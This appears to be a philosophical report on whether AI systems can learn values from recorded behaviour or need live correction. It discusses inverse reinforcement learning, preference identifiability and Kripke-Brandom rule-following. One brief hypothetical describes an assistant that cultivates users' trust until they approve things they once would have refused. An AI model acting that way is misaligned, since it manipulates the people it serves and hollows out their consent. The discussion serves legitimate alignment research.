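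Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, applies this argument to systems that learn values from examples. He considers *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a learner tries to infer from someone's behaviour what reward they are pursuing. Developers could apply it to a moral expert or to a large dataset of ordinary conduct. They could also let many artificial agents interact in a simulated society and keep the most moral ones. But someone still has to decide who the expert is, whose conduct belongs in the dataset, or what makes one agent more moral than another. Gabriel concludes that a system can't become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, since people could be mistaken. He accepts that such data may help a system understand human values.

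Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, adds that a recorded choice doesn't reveal why the person made it. Someone who prefers answer A to answer B may be acting on a deep commitment or a whim, following the crowd, misreading the options, or trying to influence what the system does later. The record is the same in all five cases, and Spizzirri holds that no amount of further behavioural data would resolve the ambiguity. This is too strong as a claim about motives. Asking again a week later would probably reveal a whim, and a second question would often expose a misreading. But learning that a choice expressed a deep commitment doesn't show that the commitment is good.

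### Does it help to keep revising?

Spizzirri objects to *closure*, the point at which a specification of value stops changing in response to the process it governs. He doesn't reject such specifications altogether.

In one of his examples, developers train an assistant to get users' consent before it does anything important. At the time, consent means explicit approval. The assistant then becomes part of people's lives and builds their trust, because trusting users are easier to help. They start to approve things they would once have refused. Their approval can now be explicit without being freely given, and a rule made before the two differed doesn't specify which one the assistant needs.

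Spizzirri thinks more frequent training would not solve this. Retraining a system every month replaces one fixed target with another, and a system that adjusts its weights continuously may still be moving towards the same fixed objective. He proposes that a system's continuing dealings with people should form its values and be able to change the concepts in which it understands them. He calls this *constitutive developmental coupling*.

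This is a reasonable response to concepts that go out of date, but it doesn't close Hume's gap between facts and norms. Spizzirri agrees that nothing can close it in the philosophical sense, but says the continuing process provides a bridge that data could not. That process, though, consists of events such as a user objecting, the system replying and the user accepting the reply, so a correction is also a fact about what someone said or did.

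A hypothetical apprentice joins a firm where everyone falsifies the safety records. His colleagues correct him whenever he writes down a true figure, answer his questions, and rethink their methods when inspections change. After a year of constant interaction, he is skilled at falsifying records. To say that he has learned the wrong thing, we need a standard that his colleagues' corrections didn't give him.

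Spizzirri could reply that a firm of cheats is not the right kind of moral community. He wants systems to deal with many people, face the real consequences of their actions and take part in moral discussion that is open to revision. But choosing the right kind of community already requires a moral judgement.

He acknowledges other risks, including that values developed through interaction might drift away from human ones, or that someone might manipulate the process. Whoever monitors the process also needs a specification of what to look for, which could become fixed too. He argues that people can at least observe such failures and intervene, as they do when a child's moral development goes wrong. He concedes that the strongest objection to his paper is that "open specification", his name for the alternative, is a placeholder for a solution.

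### What corrections add once a premise is granted

A learner can cross the gap if someone supplies a premise. For example:

- Ana told her assistant that it should not have opened her letter, and she still thinks so after hearing its reasons.
- An assistant ought to follow the considered corrections of the person it works for.
- Therefore, the assistant ought not to open such letters.

The second line does the moral work. Once the assistant accepts it, every considered correction from Ana is evidence about what to do. How much the assistant needs to interact depends on the premise:

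| Premise | What the assistant needs |
|---|---|
| Do what people usually do | A log of behaviour |
| Do what Ana would approve of on reflection | Evidence of her reflective judgements, live or recorded |
| Follow Ana's corrections | Her verdicts on the assistant's own actions |
| Do not open Ana's letters unless she agrees | Her agreement |

The last premise makes interaction necessary as a way to get permission more than information. A surgeon may be 99% sure that a patient would agree to an operation, but he still has to ask her, because even an accurate prediction would not give him her permission. A signed form is enough, but only because it records her own agreement, so no number of forms from other patients could replace it.

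None of these premises determines whose corrections should count when people disagree. Gabriel argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the one true moral theory. A learner can learn from corrections that people disagree, but it needs such a principle to decide what to do about it.

### Closing the commuter's road

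Even someone who accepts that a learner should serve a person's preferences has to find out what they are. Suppose a commuter can take three roads:

| Road | Time | View |
|---|---|---|
| Coast road | 30 minutes | Good |
| Motorway | 35 minutes | None |
| Hill lane | 50 minutes | Good |

A driver takes the coast road, which is both fast and scenic, every day. A log of 1,000 journeys fits a liking for speed and a liking for scenery equally well. If the council closes the coast road, her next journey will show whether she would spend an extra 15 minutes on the scenic hill lane for the view or take the motorway instead. Her choice would be just as informative if a flood had closed the road, and a record of what she did during a flood would provide the same information.

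A learner could also measure how many minutes the view is worth by adding delays to one road or the other and halving the range of possible answers with each journey, as in the search for a cut-off on a line. If the answer lies between 0 and 32 minutes, five journeys would narrow it to a one-minute range.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a general version of this problem. A person has a reward function θ that stays the same in every task and covers things like courtesy to pedestrians. Each task adds a known reward R, such as one for parking the car. The person acts optimally for θ + R, and the learner has to find θ. A single task never identifies θ, because infinitely many reward functions would produce the same behaviour. If θ and another reward function lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task, they differ only by a constant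 added to every state, which makes no practical difference.

If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find θ quickly. In each state, it sets a task reward R(s) for staying and offers the person a choice between staying there for good and moving to a reference state with a reward of zero. If the person stays, θ(s) + R(s) must be at least zero, and if she leaves, it must be at most zero. Each demonstration covers all the states and halves the range of possible values for each. If the values lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine them all to within 0.01, whatever the number of states. A list planned in advance would need 127 tasks for the same precision, so the advantage of choosing tasks interactively is sample efficiency.

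The learner has a harder job if the tasks come from outside. In this version, it proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. The algorithm keeps a region of possible values for θ, acts on the values at its centre, and cuts away about half the region after each mistake. With d values to learn, it makes at most this many mistakes:

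2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε)

For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 1,570. Amin and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm makes at least on the order of d · log(1/ε) mistakes.

This guarantee limits the number of mistakes but doesn't ensure that the learner will ever find θ. If the same task keeps coming up, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake. A car that copied the commuter's route would please her every day until the coast road closed, even if it had no information about why she chose that route.

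Amin and colleagues also consider a person who demonstrates single episodes instead of whole policies. They have her start from the state where the learner went wrong, because an episode she started from the beginning might never reach it. For the same reason, DAgger collects expert labels for the states the learner visits.

### Preferences or mistakes?

Amin and colleagues assume that the person always acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all her biases and errors. An observer sees only the policy p(R) and has to infer both R and p from it.

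In the commuter's case, at least three explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses | Coast road open | Coast road closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| To arrive early | Takes the road that serves her aim best | Coast road | Motorway |
| To arrive late | Takes the road that serves her aim worst | Coast road | Motorway |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit for each situation | Coast road | Motorway |

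Closing the road rules out a strong liking for scenery only if we assume that she is good at getting what she wants. Closing more roads would not separate the three rows. For any planner p, we can define an opposite planner −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Reversing both the planner and the reward then gives (−p)(−R) = p(R), which is the original policy in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that makes the reward function fit the policy.

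Talking to the person doesn't solve the problem either. The theorem already assumes that the observer knows her policy perfectly, and a state in this model can include the whole history up to that point. The policy can therefore cover how she would answer any question and correct any mistake. Someone who always acts against her own aims might also describe them wrongly. Even unlimited interaction would reveal at most the complete policy, which isn't enough to identify her aims.

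Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing two signs adds almost nothing to that length, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Some absurd pairs are among the simplest, such as one in which the person has no preferences and the planner always outputs the observed policy.

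The explanation most people would consider reasonable is probably longer, because it has to include the size of every bias. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's preferences and errors would need many such details. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and all the comparisons of length assume a reasonable programming language.

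*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, compares the problem with physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. The choice between explanations of the commuter's preferences matters even when they predict the same behaviour, because an assistant that wants to help her should get her to work early if one explanation is right and late if another is.

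People judge each other's aims and errors, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these assumptions don't come from observation. If a learner assumes that people seldom act directly against their own aims, it can discard the second row of the table, and closing roads and asking questions become informative again.

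Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", with the person's reward function as the "ought". But what the commuter wants is a fact about her, and it doesn't settle what she should do. She might want to drive at twice the speed limit, for example. A learner therefore needs one assumption to infer her preferences from her behaviour, and another to infer what anyone should do from those preferences.

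### Does grasping a norm require taking part?

This report has so far treated interaction mainly as a source of evidence, but some philosophers hold that it is part of what it means to grasp a norm. Their argument starts from a puzzle about following rules. In *Rule-Following II*, Reiland describes following a rule as acting in a particular case while something general seems both to guide and constrain us.

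The best-known version comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic claims that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*, which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Every sum you have done fits both rules, so the sceptic asks what makes 125 the right answer.

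If you say that you learned a general rule for adding, the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule too. Appealing to your disposition to answer 125 doesn't help either, because a disposition explains what someone would answer, not what they should answer. For example, some people are disposed to forget to carry, and answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that they made a mistake, but a theory based on dispositions implies that they meant something else by "plus".

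The same puzzle arises for moral norms. A lifetime of returning borrowed books fits the rule "return what you borrow", but it also fits "return what you borrow until 2040". *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) concludes that a model based only on finite past uses can't capture the meaning of any expression.

On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein explains rule-following by looking at what people do together rather than searching for a hidden fact inside one person. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarises this as public practice, communal agreement and shared standards of correction. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies the idea to machines. It argues that a machine can produce correct sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means belonging to a practice in which others can evaluate,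 correct and justify what one does.

The philosopher Robert Brandom gives a detailed account of such practices. According to Maroldi (2015), he takes Wittgenstein to reject two simpler views. *Regulism* identifies norms with explicit rules, which leads to a regress because applying a rule correctly would need another rule. *Regularism* identifies norms with regularities in behaviour. In one of Brandom's examples, people show a certain kind of leaf before they enter a hut. Showing the leaf is a requirement and not just a habit if anyone who fails to do it is not allowed to attend the weekly festival. In *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, Brandom describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping, in which each speaker tracks what everyone is committed to and entitled to. His *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts* (2000) holds that only those who give and ask for reasons are applying concepts.

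A log could include the exclusions from the festival, and a learner could work out from it that the leaf is compulsory. The argument for participation therefore has to hold even for a log that contains every correction and every reason anyone gave. Its strongest version rests on the difference between describing a commitment and having one. A talking doll might say "I promise" at the right moments, but nobody can ask it why it broke its word or release it from a promise. Someone who promises has to answer for what they do next. A transcript of a thousand disputes about promises shows other people answering for their conduct, but reading it doesn't make the reader answerable for anything. On this view, more data could not give a learner commitments of its own.

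### A finite history of correction

If finite past use can't determine a rule, a finite history of correction can't either. A teacher who has corrected 10,000 of a pupil's sums, all with numbers below 57, has not ruled out quus, a function that matches addition for those numbers but gives 5 if either number is 57 or more. The sceptic can also reinterpret the word "wrong". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the sceptical conclusion that no fact about a speaker's behavioural, mental or social life determines what she means. The puzzle therefore gives no reason to prefer live corrections to recorded ones as evidence about a rule.

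A live teacher has a practical advantage because she can respond when the pupil gets 68 + 57 wrong, but her response settles only that case and leaves infinitely many open. In Kripke's solution, the community treats someone as adding if their answers agree with everyone else's often enough and their mistakes are not often bizarre. Taking part gives the pupil acceptance as someone who adds, but doesn't supply the missing fact about what "plus" means.

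The philosophical foundations are also open to dispute. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* calls the opening chapter of Brandom's main book, *Making It Explicit*, one of the book's least satisfactory parts.

Even if grasping a norm requires participation, a system trained on records might still take part after training. *Asymmetric Communication* argues that training on human language does not by itself make a system a participant in practices of correction. That is right, but it leaves open whether the system could become one once people argue with it and hold it to its answers.

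Spizzirri doubts that today's language models participate in the sense that matters. A model may accept an objection during a conversation, but its weights stay the same and the next conversation starts afresh. A person who forgot every promise overnight would be a poor participant too. Such forgetting is a reason to give a system a lasting memory of its commitments, but it doesn't show that the system has to learn its norms by interacting.

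### Learning, taking part and being right

Whether a football referee could learn the skill of refereeing entirely from recorded matches is an empirical question, like those about driving and Atari games. The mistakes in the recordings would be other referees', so she might get little practice in correcting her own.

A referee who trained on recordings still has to go onto the pitch to exercise the skill. There she gives a penalty, the players protest, the captain asks why, and an assessor reviews her decision. A referee who trained in live matches would also have to answer for each new decision. Brandom's account therefore gives good grounds for thinking that *exercising* a grasp of norms involves other people, but much weaker grounds for thinking that *acquiring* it must.

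Whether a referee was right to award a penalty depends on the laws of the game and what the defender did. If two referees give the same decision on the same grounds, they are equally justified, even if one learned from films and the other on the pitch. The decision doesn't become wrong however many spectators protest, though a spectator may have noticed a fact that shows it was wrong. It is harder to settle whether an action is morally justified, because people also disagree about the rules, but this too depends on the reasons for the action and not on how the agent learned them.

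Spizzirri would resist separating acquiring values from exercising them, because he thinks interaction must maintain values after it has formed them. Researchers could test part of this claim by training one model through live disputes about its own conduct and another on recordings of disputes between other people, then letting both deal with people who raise unfamiliar objections. They should measure whether each model accepts good objections, rejects bad ones and still acts on the outcome in later conversations. They could then withhold all further correction. If both models kept their standards in new situations, that would count against the claim that values need continuing interaction. If both deteriorated at the same rate, continuing correction would matter more than how the models had first learned.
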